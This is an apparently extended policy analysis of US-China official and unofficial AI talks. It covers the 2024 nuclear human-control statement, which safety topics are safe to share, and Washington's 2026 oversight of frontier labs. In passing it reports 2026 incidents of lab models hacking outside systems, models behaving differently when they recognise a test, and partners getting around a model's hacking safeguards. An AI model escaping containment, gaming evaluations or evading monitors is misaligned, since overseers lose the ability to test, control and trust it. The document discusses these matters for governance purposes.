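On 15 November 2023, a few weeks after the second of these company meetings, Biden and Xi met in Woodside, California. They agreed on the need to bring government experts together to address the risks of advanced AI. This was the first commitment to official talks on the subject, and the officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024.

Each government published its own account afterwards. The White House released the *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024), and Geopolitechs' *China's readout of the first Sino-U.S. intergovernmental dialogue on AI* contains a translation of the Chinese foreign ministry's account.

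| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders | Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department | Yang Tao, who headed the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania |
| Other agencies | Commerce Department | Science and industry ministries, the economic planning commission, the internet regulator, the Communist Party's foreign affairs office |
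| Main message | AI has to be safe, secure and trustworthy if countries are to benefit from it | Countries should agree on global AI rules, with the United Nations in the leading role |
| Complaint | Misuse of AI, including by China | American restrictions on Chinese AI |

The meeting produced no joint statement or decisions. China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) reported that few people had expected any, and RSIS's *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024) noted that the officials were mid-level and that both governments had set low expectations. CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), posted on the Chinese government's English website, gave a sharper version of the Chinese complaint, referring to American "restrictions and repression".

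Later American accounts mostly blame a mismatch between the delegations. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, write that Washington sent technical experts and Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials, so the discussion drifted into politics and trade. The official delegation lists only partly support this. Yang, who led for China, handled relations with the United States, while Chhabra and Center handled technology policy. But the Chinese delegation also included officials from the science and industry ministries and the internet regulator, who could presumably have discussed AI risk if their instructions had allowed it.

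Ryan Hass, who moderated the 2025 discussion at Brookings, puts more weight on the preparation. He has called the meeting "shambolic" because the two sides arrived with different ideas of the agenda and of what they would achieve. China-US Focus had mentioned months of preparation, but diplomats may have spent them arranging the meeting without agreeing on its purpose. Hass's explanation fits the official accounts better than a shortage of engineers does. The Americans wanted to discuss how AI might cause harm, while the Chinese also wanted to discuss the UN and the American controls that were holding back their industry.

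The two sides also had different interests, which better preparation would not have changed. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) includes a description of the Chinese side as finding extreme risks, such as losing control of a model, "a bit abstract" and not very relevant to how AI was spreading in China. Chip controls were a concrete issue that the Chinese side could raise directly with the country that had imposed them.

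Neither government's list includes anyone from an AI company. The lists also omit the defence ministries, so it is odd that MacCarthy and Schonander describe the meeting as focused on military applications.

Wang Yi and the American national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, met in Beijing in late August 2024. The Chinese announcement afterwards pointed to a second round of government talks on AI, according to Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*, but the Biden administration ended in January 2025 without one. In September 2026, Xiao Qian still counted Geneva as the last official AI dialogue (*Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, 2026).

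No single cause explains this on the available evidence. The disappointing first round gave officials little to build on. The dispute over chip controls continued, and after the American election in November 2024, Beijing had good reason to wait to see what the next president wanted. Xiao, writing about the prospects for new talks, considers the main obstacles political rather than technical, which is consistent with what is known about 2024.

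### The nuclear statement of November 2024

Presidents Biden and Xi produced a result on AI when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) reported that they had agreed on a need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The English version of the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024) uses the same words. Both governments added a general sentence about considering the risks of military AI and developing it prudently and responsibly.

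In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Sullivan said the two countries had never made such a statement before. He did not think anyone was about to give AI control of nuclear weapons, but he argued that two nuclear powers with advanced AI ran a long-term risk if they could not agree on anything in this area, and that they had to start somewhere.

The statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Armed forces could still use AI to detect an attack, analyse intelligence, recommend targets or pass on orders. If an AI system had produced the false radar warning in the earlier missile example, and a president had believed it and ordered a nuclear strike, a human would still have made the decision and both governments would have complied with the statement's wording.

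The presidents also did not define "human control", including how much time the person deciding must have or whether that person must be able to check what the machine reports. They announced no inspections, notifications or further meetings on the subject. Their statement does not mention the companies whose models might one day do some of the analysis. It also did not bind the next administration. Sullivan answered "No, obviously not" when a reporter asked whether there was any assurance that Trump would carry it out.

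In the 2026 collection by Xiao and colleagues, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua values the statement as a clear red line but agrees that it needs more detail. He considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and communications unrealistic. He suggests that the two countries identify the risk at each step, from deploying a weapon to deciding to use it.

MacCarthy and Schonander see the statement as less than an agreement. They argue that each country had its own reasons to keep humans in charge and would have done so whatever the other did, leaving only the timing and setting of the announcement to negotiate.

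That is probably right about the policy, but it makes the announcement sound easier than it was, because a government can follow a rule for years and still be reluctant to say so in public. A reporter in Lima pointed out that China had refused earlier that year to sign a document in Seoul that ruled out AI in nuclear launches. Asked whether Beijing had changed its position, Sullivan said the two countries had not had this agreement at Woodside and had it now. He would not speak for Chinese decision-making. Beijing may have objected to something else in the Seoul document, or preferred to make the promise directly to an American president.

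### Did the unofficial talks prepare the statement?

Several people who took part in the unofficial talks believe the talks helped produce the presidents' statement on human control of nuclear launches. Shanahan makes the strongest claim, saying in NPR's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026) that the statement "was only possible by years of quiet dialogue at the Track Two level". Kahl was more careful in January 2025. He said that human control of nuclear launches was one of the points the Brookings-Tsinghua teams had agreed on, and that he was proud the presidents had endorsed it. An anonymous participant in the Thailand talks made a related claim about the Woodside summit, telling DefenseScoop that AI would probably not have been among its results if unofficial talks had not first made officials on both sides comfortable with the subject.

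Brookings published the experts' shared position on nuclear decisions before the officials met in May 2024, at least six months before the Lima meeting. The experts could also take the idea to people in the American government, since Shanahan's colleagues were briefing the Pentagon and Kahl had been one of its most senior officials.

The evidence doesn't support the claim by Forrest, whose foundation helped to pay for the dialogue, that the progress on human control of nuclear weapons came from the publication of the glossary. The glossary appeared in August 2024, months after the experts had announced their agreement, and none of its first six terms is specifically about nuclear weapons. It might have helped officials to understand each other that autumn, but nobody has described an official using it.

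The larger difficulty is that many others had the same idea. In Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023), experts already saw AI in nuclear command as a likely point of agreement, and the Chinese had shown signs of being receptive. A week after the Geneva meeting, the RSIS commentary proposed human control of nuclear weapons as a subject for the next official talks. Diplomats looking for a point of agreement between Biden and Xi could easily have found this one without help from Brookings or Tsinghua.

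The role of Track 2 meetings is better documented in the case of the military talks that China cut off after Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022. Sarah Beran, then the top China official on the National Security Council, told NPR that the Americans used Track 2 meetings to float ideas about how the talks might resume, at what level and on what topics. Officials then negotiated over these ideas in formal channels, and Biden and Xi agreed at Woodside to restart the talks. Beran's account is stronger evidence because she worked on the official side and can say which ideas moved from the Track 2 meetings into the formal channels.

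Nobody has given a comparable account of the nuclear statement. Such an account would have to come from an official who worked on the text and could say where the wording came from, or from a dialogue memo that reached the negotiators before they began drafting. Sullivan mentioned no unofficial talks when reporters in Lima asked him how the agreement had come about. Sun does not credit them either, although he works at the Tsinghua centre that co-hosts the dialogue and would have reason to. This silence is only weak evidence that the talks had no influence, because governments that use unofficial talks for their deniability are unlikely to credit them publicly.

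Evidence from the Chinese side would be the most useful, because American officials had been pressing for rules on military AI for some time, while Beijing had refused to sign in Seoul. The Party had overruled its own experts in the nuclear dialogue, so agreement among experts is not enough to move the leadership. Both governments may well have learned from the AI dialogues that the other would accept a sentence about human control. But Shanahan's claim that only the dialogues could have produced that sentence goes beyond the evidence, since no participant has explained what changed in Beijing between Seoul and Lima.

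## 2024 and 2025: what companies can discuss without giving away secrets

In May 2024, a few months after the company meetings in Geneva became public, Guest and Williams of the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) published a guide to what participants in such talks can discuss without leaking sensitive information. Other researchers looked for subjects on which the two countries already had common ground.

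### Two kinds of leak

Guest and Williams worry about proliferation, where talks spread knowledge of how to build AI with offensive or dual-use abilities. Even talks about safety can do this. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and training steers the model towards the answers they prefer. This makes the model less likely to misbehave, but also more useful for whatever its owner wants. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) adds that developers can use the technique to instil Communist Party ideology as easily as American values. Interpretability research, which studies the inner workings of models so that people can check them, has also occasionally inspired more efficient designs.

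Their other worry is that participants will reveal how capable their country's models are, even though their government wants to keep that secret. Participants might do this deliberately to build trust, or by accident. If a researcher mentions that her company has just started testing whether its models can help with cyberattacks, listeners may conclude that its newest model is good at them. A rival can use such information to avoid competing where the other country is strong, or to attack its weaknesses.

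The two leaks can occur separately. Saying that an unreleased model can find serious software flaws reveals how capable it is without helping anyone build it. Explaining how a model already on sale was trained helps others build one like it, but reveals nothing new about what it can do.

Companies that keep to safe topics can still lose secrets to theft, for example if someone copies a delegate's laptop. Force Distance Times (2024) cites the case of Westinghouse, whose reactor design China adopted under a 2006 cooperation agreement with the United States. Over the next decade, entities tied to the Chinese government stole technical and design data from the company, and by 2020 China had a state-owned competitor. Guest and Williams deliberately leave espionage out of their analysis, which covers what people say about agenda items.

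### How IAPS sorted the topics

Guest and Williams grouped possible topics under seven themes and asked whether a useful discussion of each topic would require non-public technical details or non-public information about models' abilities. If it required neither, they rated the topic as lower risk. These ratings are reasoned judgments rather than measurements. Guest and Williams did not try to decide how much leakage would be worth accepting in return for fewer accidents.

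| Theme | Lower risk | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|
| Company practices | Lessons from risk assessments, outside audits and red teaming (trying to make a model misbehave) | Details of how a company audits a model, which can reveal its design or training data |
| National regulation | Lessons from writing and enforcing rules | Which dangers are most urgent, if the answer draws on unreleased models |
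| International rules | Which risks need joint action, and what no developer should do | Evidence from experiments on unreleased models |
| Keeping dangerous AI from others | When to withhold research from publication | How a company protects its models' parameters from theft |
| How accidents could happen | Published research and scenarios | Problems seen in unreleased models |
| Safety techniques | Detecting unusual behaviour, discouraging models from seeking power, making interactions between AI systems safer | Better ways of using human feedback in training |
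| Testing | Auditors' access and independence, tests for evading human control | Tests for offensive abilities, such as knowledge of biological weapons |

The safety techniques they consider safer to share do little to make a model more useful. Detecting unusual behaviour is a safeguard, and a model that avoids gaining influence may be worse at some tasks. Their case for sharing work on interactions between AI systems is weaker. They argue that this work improves the interactions rather than the systems, and mention the 2010 "flash crash", in which trading algorithms disrupted financial markets. But when many AI agents work together on one task, smoother interaction makes the group more capable.

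A model may fail a task only because someone asked it badly, so testers try to draw out its best performance with carefully written instructions or additional training. A good test for a dangerous ability therefore includes a partial recipe for producing it. Guest and Williams think a rival could easily misuse the recipe from a test for offensive abilities, such as weapons knowledge, but they find it harder to imagine how a rival would attack another country with a model that escapes its own operators' control. They admit that tests of whether a model can copy itself and act independently might also help developers build better AI agents.

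Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, were more cautious about testing. They considered whether joint research would advance dangerous AI everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose other national secrets, or create opportunities for sabotage. They therefore judged joint work on tests and shared computing infrastructure harder than work on common safety procedures or verification, meaning ways to check claims about AI. For example, a method for confirming how much computing power a company used to train a model need not reveal anything else about the model. They compared this limited disclosure to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let others fly over their territory using only sensors of an agreed resolution.

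RAND went further and suggested that it might be safer to avoid technical cooperation and discuss risk management or incident reporting instead. All three sources favour talks about procedures but disagree about how much technical detail those talks can safely include.

### Where the two countries' concerns overlap

A topic that is safe to discuss may still interest only one side. In 2024, many Americans were unsure whether Chinese experts worried about extreme risks. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) collected public statements by officials, company experts and senior academics in both countries. In one, computer scientists at Peking University wrote that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, would by default be catastrophic. China's cybersecurity standards committee had also told AI providers to be cautious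 about models that could deceive people or copy themselves.

Wasil and Durgin searched specifically for statements that acknowledged such dangers, so their collection shows that influential Chinese experts held these views, but not how common the views were. The collection is compatible with the account that Chinese officials in Geneva found extreme risks abstract. The clearest difference they found was that Chinese standards also treated politically forbidden content, such as calls to overthrow the socialist system, as a security risk.

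Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues made a more systematic comparison in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025). In April 2024 they gathered 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, including laws, draft laws, standards, company white papers and technical reports on models. Researchers read them in the original languages and labelled passages by the risk or type of rule they concerned, using categories adapted from a Georgetown University database. This produced 241 Chinese and 189 American passages. Two of the researchers then separately rated the overlap on each subject as strong, moderate or weak, and settled disagreements by discussion.

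In one comparison of American and Chinese documents, overlap was strong on the need for AI to be reliable, on the need for users to know what they are dealing with, and on using AI to improve safety. Overlap was moderate on dangerous capabilities, cybersecurity, model testing and outside audits. The American documents favoured outside auditors for their independence, while the Chinese ones tended to treat them as an option for companies that could not do the work themselves. Overlap was weak on privacy, legal liability, risk assessments and disclosing information about AI systems.

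Guest and Williams had listed risk assessments among the safer topics, but talks about them could still make little progress. Both countries care about dangerous capabilities, but talks about those are riskier because the details are sensitive.

Siddiqui and colleagues make four recommendations, each for different participants:

- Governments should use their official dialogue to discuss tests for abilities that threaten national security, and how to keep advanced AI from terrorists and other non-state groups.
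- Governments and companies should discuss technical standards for reliability, robustness and adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a system fail), but only for the safety of commercial products.
- Industry groups should involve Chinese companies in work on labelling AI-generated content and tracing its origin, or set up separate talks with them.
- Track 2 dialogues should explore newer ideas, such as registering powerful models or using AI to test other AI.

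The second recommendation, as worded in *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance*, a summary by Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues (2025), gives companies a role alongside the governments. The full study gives less detail about who should attend. Leaving weapons-related tests to governments makes sense, since only they can decide which national secrets to share, but their officials would still need company staff to explain the tests.

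The study has two main weaknesses. The researchers did not calculate how often their ratings matched before discussion, so it is hard to know whether another team would rate the overlaps the same way. The American evidence also relies heavily on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since rescinded. The researchers acknowledge this, and point out that the subjects with common ground are not necessarily the most valuable ones to discuss.

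### A conversation about biological weapons tests

Suppose an American company sends a researcher to a Track 1.5 meeting, and a Chinese counterpart asks how the company tests whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

She can explain when in a model's development the company runs the test, whether the testers are independent of the team that built the model, what kinds of specialist take part, and whether they test the model with its safeguards switched off. She can also explain who sees the results, who can delay a release, and what happens when specialists disagree. Much of this may already be in the company's published safety policy, but her counterpart can ask her why the company does it that way and what went wrong the first time.

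She should not share the test questions or the correct answers. Questions written by specialists can show which steps in making a weapon are difficult. RAND warns that developers could use a test of hacking ability to train a model to hack, and a biology test could be used in the same way. Bucknall and colleagues add that a test lets anyone trying to build a dangerous system measure their progress. A leak would also spoil the test, because a model trained on the questions may score well by remembering the answers.

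Methods for drawing out the ability are at least as sensitive. Bucknall and colleagues give a harmless example. Testers and users found that telling a model to "think step by step" made it much better at many tasks, and some developers later built the instruction into their products. A similar trick for weapons biology would be immediately useful to a weapon maker.

Some answers are neither clearly safe nor clearly secret. A company representative who says that her company brought in more biologists last month may reveal something about its next model. She can avoid this by describing a policy that applies to every model, or by saying what the company would do if a model reached a certain threshold. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) proposes levels of detail that companies could give outside testers, starting with a general description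 of their internal tests. The company chooses those testers, so a rival's delegation should not get more than the least detailed level. Export law and the company's commercial interests may further limit what she can say.

Even this limited conversation could correct a serious mistake. Siddiqui and colleagues found that a Chinese state-linked institute's tests classed hazardous chemicals as illegal content, in the same category as gambling and pornography. The American government was more concerned with how much more a would-be attacker could do with AI than with the internet alone.

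Suppose a Chinese tester asks a model 100 forbidden questions and it refuses to answer 98, so it passes. Suppose also that an American tester switches off the refusals and gives two groups of non-specialists a harmless task about as difficult as those the forbidden questions concern. In the group using only the internet, 10 percent succeed, compared with 30 percent in the group that also uses the model. The Chinese test measures how often the model refuses, while the American test measures how much the model would help someone who got past the refusals.

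The American result is especially important for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and alter. MacCarthy and Schonander note that this makes it difficult to keep a developer's safeguards in place. The American researcher can explain all of this without revealing any test questions.

### Are the safe topics too general to matter?

One objection to this approach is that it leaves nothing worth discussing. If participants can mention only public information and general procedures, their governments could read the companies' published policies instead of holding a meeting. The biology example partly answers this objection, since a general point about what a test measures could change which models a country considers safe.

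In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) suggests that specialists exchange testing methods that would improve safety much more than capability, and discuss broader approaches if the details prove too risky. He accepts that Americans cannot simply believe a Chinese official who says that Beijing takes a danger seriously. But he argues that a long conversation often shows whether the other side has thought hard about a problem and worked on safeguards. This is useful evidence of what that side might do, though not a guarantee.

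A nuclear precedent supports the idea that basic information can be valuable. In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links, locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. According to Bucknall and colleagues, the early locks were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets. RAND adds that earlier contacts between American and Soviet experts helped, and that a lack of such contacts later made it harder to share the technology with China and Pakistan.

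But American officials also feared that better locks would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons at higher readiness. AI safety could have a similar effect if greater reliability led an army to use a model in more dangerous roles.

The objection is stronger when a government wants to know whether a particular company has tested a particular model properly, because an employee can describe a good procedure that nobody follows. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* argues that outsiders could not tell an AI programme that complied with a treaty from one that broke it. General conversation cannot solve that problem, but it can help two developers who both want to avoid an accident and who may be making different mistakes.

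### What has changed since 2025

The best Chinese models were about 3 percent behind their American rivals on benchmark scores, down from 15 percent earlier in the year, according to an October estimate by Bloomberg Intelligence cited in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). The more Chinese developers already know, the less an American can give away by describing a common method. But the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* argues that a smaller gap makes China more dangerous to the United States, and accuses Beijing of trying to close it through distillation and chip smuggling. RAND had already warned that a lead of a few months could be important if progress sped up. Both arguments support continuing to protect new methods, but not withholding ones that Chinese developers already use.

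China also has more safety work to share or protect. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026) reports that Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for extreme risks. A column in Jewish World Review cites the research group Concordia AI's finding that China's monthly output of papers on frontier AI safety rose by roughly 60 percent between June 2025 and April 2026. Concordia also found that Chinese concern had shifted from what AI systems can say to what they can do. The contrast in the biology example is therefore probably less sharp than in 2024, and Chinese researchers now have to make the same decisions about what to reveal.

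The hacks by internal OpenAI and Anthropic models in 2026 weakened the distinction between offensive abilities and evading control, because they showed that a model acting outside its intended limits can use the same skills as an attacker. A detailed test of whether a model can break out of a sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain it, may include working methods of attack. Guest and Williams supported sharing such tests because they thought a rival would struggle to turn them into weapons, but this no longer holds for tests that involve hacking. Participants could still discuss how to organise those tests.

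The same incidents have made people more eager to share. The Center for American Progress proposes that both countries publish their latest research on alignment and controlling models, and argues that such techniques give nobody a lasting advantage. That claim is too broad. Training with human feedback began as a way to make AI follow people's wishes but was later used to make better products, and research on controlling models can describe exactly how models get past their monitors. Sheehan's rule of comparing safety gains with capability gains is better, although researchers often cannot measure either in advance.

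The governments will soon have to apply a rule like this. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Bessent said in November that they expected to exchange best practices for testing models before release. At the October event that China Daily covered, Sheehan suggested that technical exchanges should cover models that behave differently when they recognise a test. A company can safely tell a rival that it has seen this problem in a released model and now makes its tests look like ordinary work. It should keep the details of how it does this private, because if they reach the internet, the next model may learn them in training.

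## Why private companies hold the most advanced capabilities, and what each government can promise for them

When American and Chinese officials exchange practices for testing AI models, they will mostly be describing how companies test their own models. Neither government has shown that it can build a general-purpose model as good as the best commercial ones. According to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, both countries also have an "expertise-authority gap". The people who know how to test advanced models usually have no power over their release, while the officials with that power usually cannot test them.

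### How the frontier came to lie in companies

Computing power is the largest expense in building an advanced AI model. Developers train a model by running huge amounts of text and other data through specialised chips and adjusting the model's parameters a little at a time. Over the past decade, they found that models trained with more computing power and data tended to be more capable, so the organisations that could pay for both took the lead.

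Anthropic's October 2026 filing for a stock market listing shows what this costs one company. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, reports that Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on computing in the second quarter of 2026 and has signed seven contracts for computing capacity and equipment worth $630 billion. It must pay about 70 percent of that whether or not it uses the capacity. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts its total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, cost about $2 billion in the 1940s, or somewhat over $30 billion at today's prices. The comparison is loose because Anthropic also needs the capacity to serve its customers, but it is one of several companies spending on this scale.

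Customers and investors pay for the computing that advanced models require. In late 2025 Anthropic earned less than 70 cents for each dollar it spent on computing, and by the second quarter of 2026 it earned more than two dollars. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, 14 times as much as a year earlier, and it raised another $65 billion from investors in late May. A successful model therefore helps pay for the computers that train the next one. Anthropic's second-quarter revenue averaged about $127 million a day, and delaying a new model is expensive because the company still owes most of the money for the computing capacity it reserved under contract.

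The American government could spend sums like these, but Congress would have to approve them, and the companies already sell the government what it wants. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to run their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

Few people know how to train and test these models, and according to the Asia Society, most of that expertise is in small teams at the leading companies. The largest group of model testers in the American government is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became head of CAISI in April 2026, but the White House forced him out four days later because he had worked at Anthropic. Excluding people who have worked at the leading companies leaves the government with few candidates who have experience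 with frontier models, but hiring them means asking them to judge their former employers.

Developers also keep their methods secret. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it left the model's size, hardware and training method out of its technical report, citing competition as one reason. An official who wanted to know why a model behaves as it does would have to ask the company.

Unreleased models are the hardest for outsiders to judge. A company may test a model and use it internally for months before selling it, and during that time nobody else can examine it without the company's permission. The advantage of having such a model may also grow if the company uses it to help build the next one. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's business plan depends on doing this, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if this approach fails.

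Governments know some things that companies don't. Since April 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after American nuclear warheads, has tested Anthropic's models in a Top Secret setting to see whether they could help someone build a nuclear or radiological weapon. Anthropic could not do this alone, because its staff cannot check a model's answers against classified weapons designs. But the government can run these tests only on models that Anthropic supplies.

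### The gap between American and Chinese models

China's leading models also come from companies, and Bloomberg Intelligence estimated that their benchmark scores trailed the American ones by only about 3 percent in October. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July, came near the best American models in some areas at a fraction of the price, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google to join White House AI safety meeting* (2026). On 3 August Alibaba released Qwen3.8-Max and described it as comparable to Anthropic's models.

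A gap of 3 percent may matter more than it sounds. Two models that can both answer most of the questions on a test will have close scores even if only one of them can do the hardest tasks. Benchmarks also usually cover only models that outsiders can use. If American companies have much stronger unreleased models, the real gap is wider than the published one, and if Chinese companies have them, it is narrower.

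How Moonshot caught up is in dispute. In July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused it of illegally acquiring Nvidia's most advanced chips and of distilling American models. Bloomberg has reported that Moonshot has access to about 20,000 Nvidia chips through an agreement with Alibaba. The American lead might last longer if Moonshot depends on distillation, because a company that copies a better model will tend to stay behind it. A company with good methods of its own could overtake the American developers.

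A limit that applied only to American developers might not keep a dangerous ability off the market for long. That gives Washington a reason to seek promises about Chinese companies too, but also makes American officials reluctant to restrain American ones.

### What is new about private control

The American government paid for the first nuclear weapons and owned the factories and materials, and in 1946 Congress gave it a monopoly on producing bomb material. Companies such as DuPont ran some of the plants as contractors, so a president who promised a rival that the country would stop producing plutonium could give the order. A president does not have this control over AI companies, which built their models with their investors' money.

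The Asia Society overstates the case when it calls AI the first technology of such importance that governments neither developed nor incubated. The Wright brothers built their aeroplane without government money and sold it to armies later. Before the First World War, the German company BASF turned Fritz Haber's method of making ammonia into an industrial process, which Germany then depended on for explosives. Governments also helped to incubate AI. The Pentagon's research agency paid for much of the early American AI research, and Canadian public money supported research on neural networks, the basis of today's models, when few companies were interested.

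A narrower, more defensible claim is that governments depend on frontier AI companies both for the product and for much of what they know about its abilities, and that the product changes every few months. Governments relied less on companies to understand earlier technologies. Armies could train their own pilots, and a government that bought ammonia could weigh it and knew what it was for. War soon brought the aircraft and ammonia industries under much closer government direction, despite their private origins.

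### How Washington found out in 2026

Early in the year, the Trump administration tried to do without one of the leading developers. Anthropic wanted to bar the use of its models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon insisted on being able to use them for "any lawful purpose". In February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and the Pentagon soon declared the company a "supply chain risk", as Kahn (2026) recounts in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*.

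In April Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, was so good at finding flaws in software that the company would not release it publicly. The systems at risk included those of banks, governments and hospitals, according to *White House to host meeting on new AI review regime* (2026). Anthropic had run the tests and decided who could use the model. The US government's nuclear specialists had been testing Anthropic's models for two years, but for weapons knowledge rather than hacking.

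Officials responded by asking for earlier access. On 5 May the administration announced voluntary agreements under which several developers would let CAISI examine models before release, according to the consultancy EY. An executive order with a 90-day period for government testing was supposed to follow that month, but companies were reportedly worried about the delay (The Washington Times, 2026). Trump cancelled the signing. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," he told reporters, as quoted by PBS, adding that he did not want to get in the way of that lead.

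On 2 June he signed a weaker version, the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Under it, the head of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified test to decide whether a model's hacking abilities make it a "covered frontier model". A developer may ask for this decision while the model is still in development. It may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", who may also get it before the public does. Nothing in the order may be read as creating a compulsory licensing system.

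The arrangement covers hacking, but not a model's escape from human control or help with biological weapons. Officials had finished the detailed framework by early August but did not publish it, and in September a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to release it (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). There is a case for secrecy, because a published threshold could reveal what American cyber forces consider dangerous. But a Chinese official who heard that a model had passed the American test would not know what the test required.

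On 12 June, ten days after signing the order, the administration compelled Anthropic to deny Mythos and Fable 5 to every foreign national, including those living in the United States and those on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic had just released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards meant to block its hacking abilities. Amazon and five other companies testing the release found a way around the safeguards, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. The Commerce Department's letter imposing the restriction warned that military intelligence officers in countries such as China and Russia might exploit the models, according to Reuters, cited by Kim (2026) in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'*.

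Anthropic received the order at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and said it had to switch the models off for everyone. It argued that the workaround was narrow and that similar abilities could be drawn out of other companies' models, which the order did not cover. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher quoted by Kahn, thought Anthropic had brought this on itself by advertising how dangerous its models were. Anthropic still wanted officials to have the power to block unsafe releases, but under a law with clear rules.

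The order probably rested on a 2018 law that lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs an export licence, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Commerce has often sent such letters to chip companies about particular Chinese customers, but no earlier letter went nearly as far. The power concerns activities that might contribute to weapons of mass destruction, and nobody has tested in court whether it covers a commercial chatbot.

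Anthropic announced on 30 June that it was restoring global access to Fable 5, according to Fortune (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that officials had spent two weeks working with the company to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests. The government had taken a leading model off the market within hours, but other companies had found the fault, and officials needed Anthropic to fix it.

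Companies complained that the reviews were unpredictable, and Treasury Secretary Bessent proposed a regulator in which they would have a large say, modelled on the industry body that oversees American stockbrokers. What they got next was lighter. On 29 September, after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed that models under test had got into outside systems, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's name for all AI). The signatories were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of control it calls for:

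- controls on each model during training and use, covering hacking, biological and chemical risks
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an outside auditor or evaluator who checks them independently
- a committee of independent board members that receives reports from the others

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duties. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Microsoft, one of the companies that let CAISI test their models, did not sign it.

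The accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force. By 31 December 2026 each company is to have an internal safety team, an outside auditor under contract and a published timetable for its technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to hold a first board committee meeting on compliance by the same date. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. An American negotiator could therefore tell Beijing in January that the companies had hired auditors, but might not be able to say what the auditors had found.

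### What Beijing controls

China's government has more formal power over its developers, although the best-known ones, such as Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba, are also private companies. Its main instrument is a registration system run by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Companies must register a generative AI service before offering it to the public, and developers of the underlying large models must pass a security assessment. The United States has no similar system. CAISI can only advise, and companies work with it by choice.

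The regulator answers to a Communist Party commission whose members include Cai Qi, Xi Jinping's chief of staff. The Asia Society expects warnings about AI to travel quickly through him from the regulator to the top leadership. The regulator also has close ties to the Party's propaganda work, and its head, Zhuang Rongwen, is a deputy head of the Party's propaganda department. These ties help to explain the weight that Chinese safety standards give to political content.

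The 2023 registration rules cover services offered to the public in China but exempt models that a company only develops or uses internally. A Chinese company could therefore have an accident like the American hacking incidents of July 2026 before it had to register the model.

Chinese developers have released many of their best models as open-weight models, publishing the parameters for anyone to download. China's regulator can shut down a chatbot, but it cannot recall files that people abroad have already copied. Washington has the same problem when an American company publishes a model's parameters. The Commerce Department could take Fable 5 offline in June only because the model ran on computers that Anthropic controlled.

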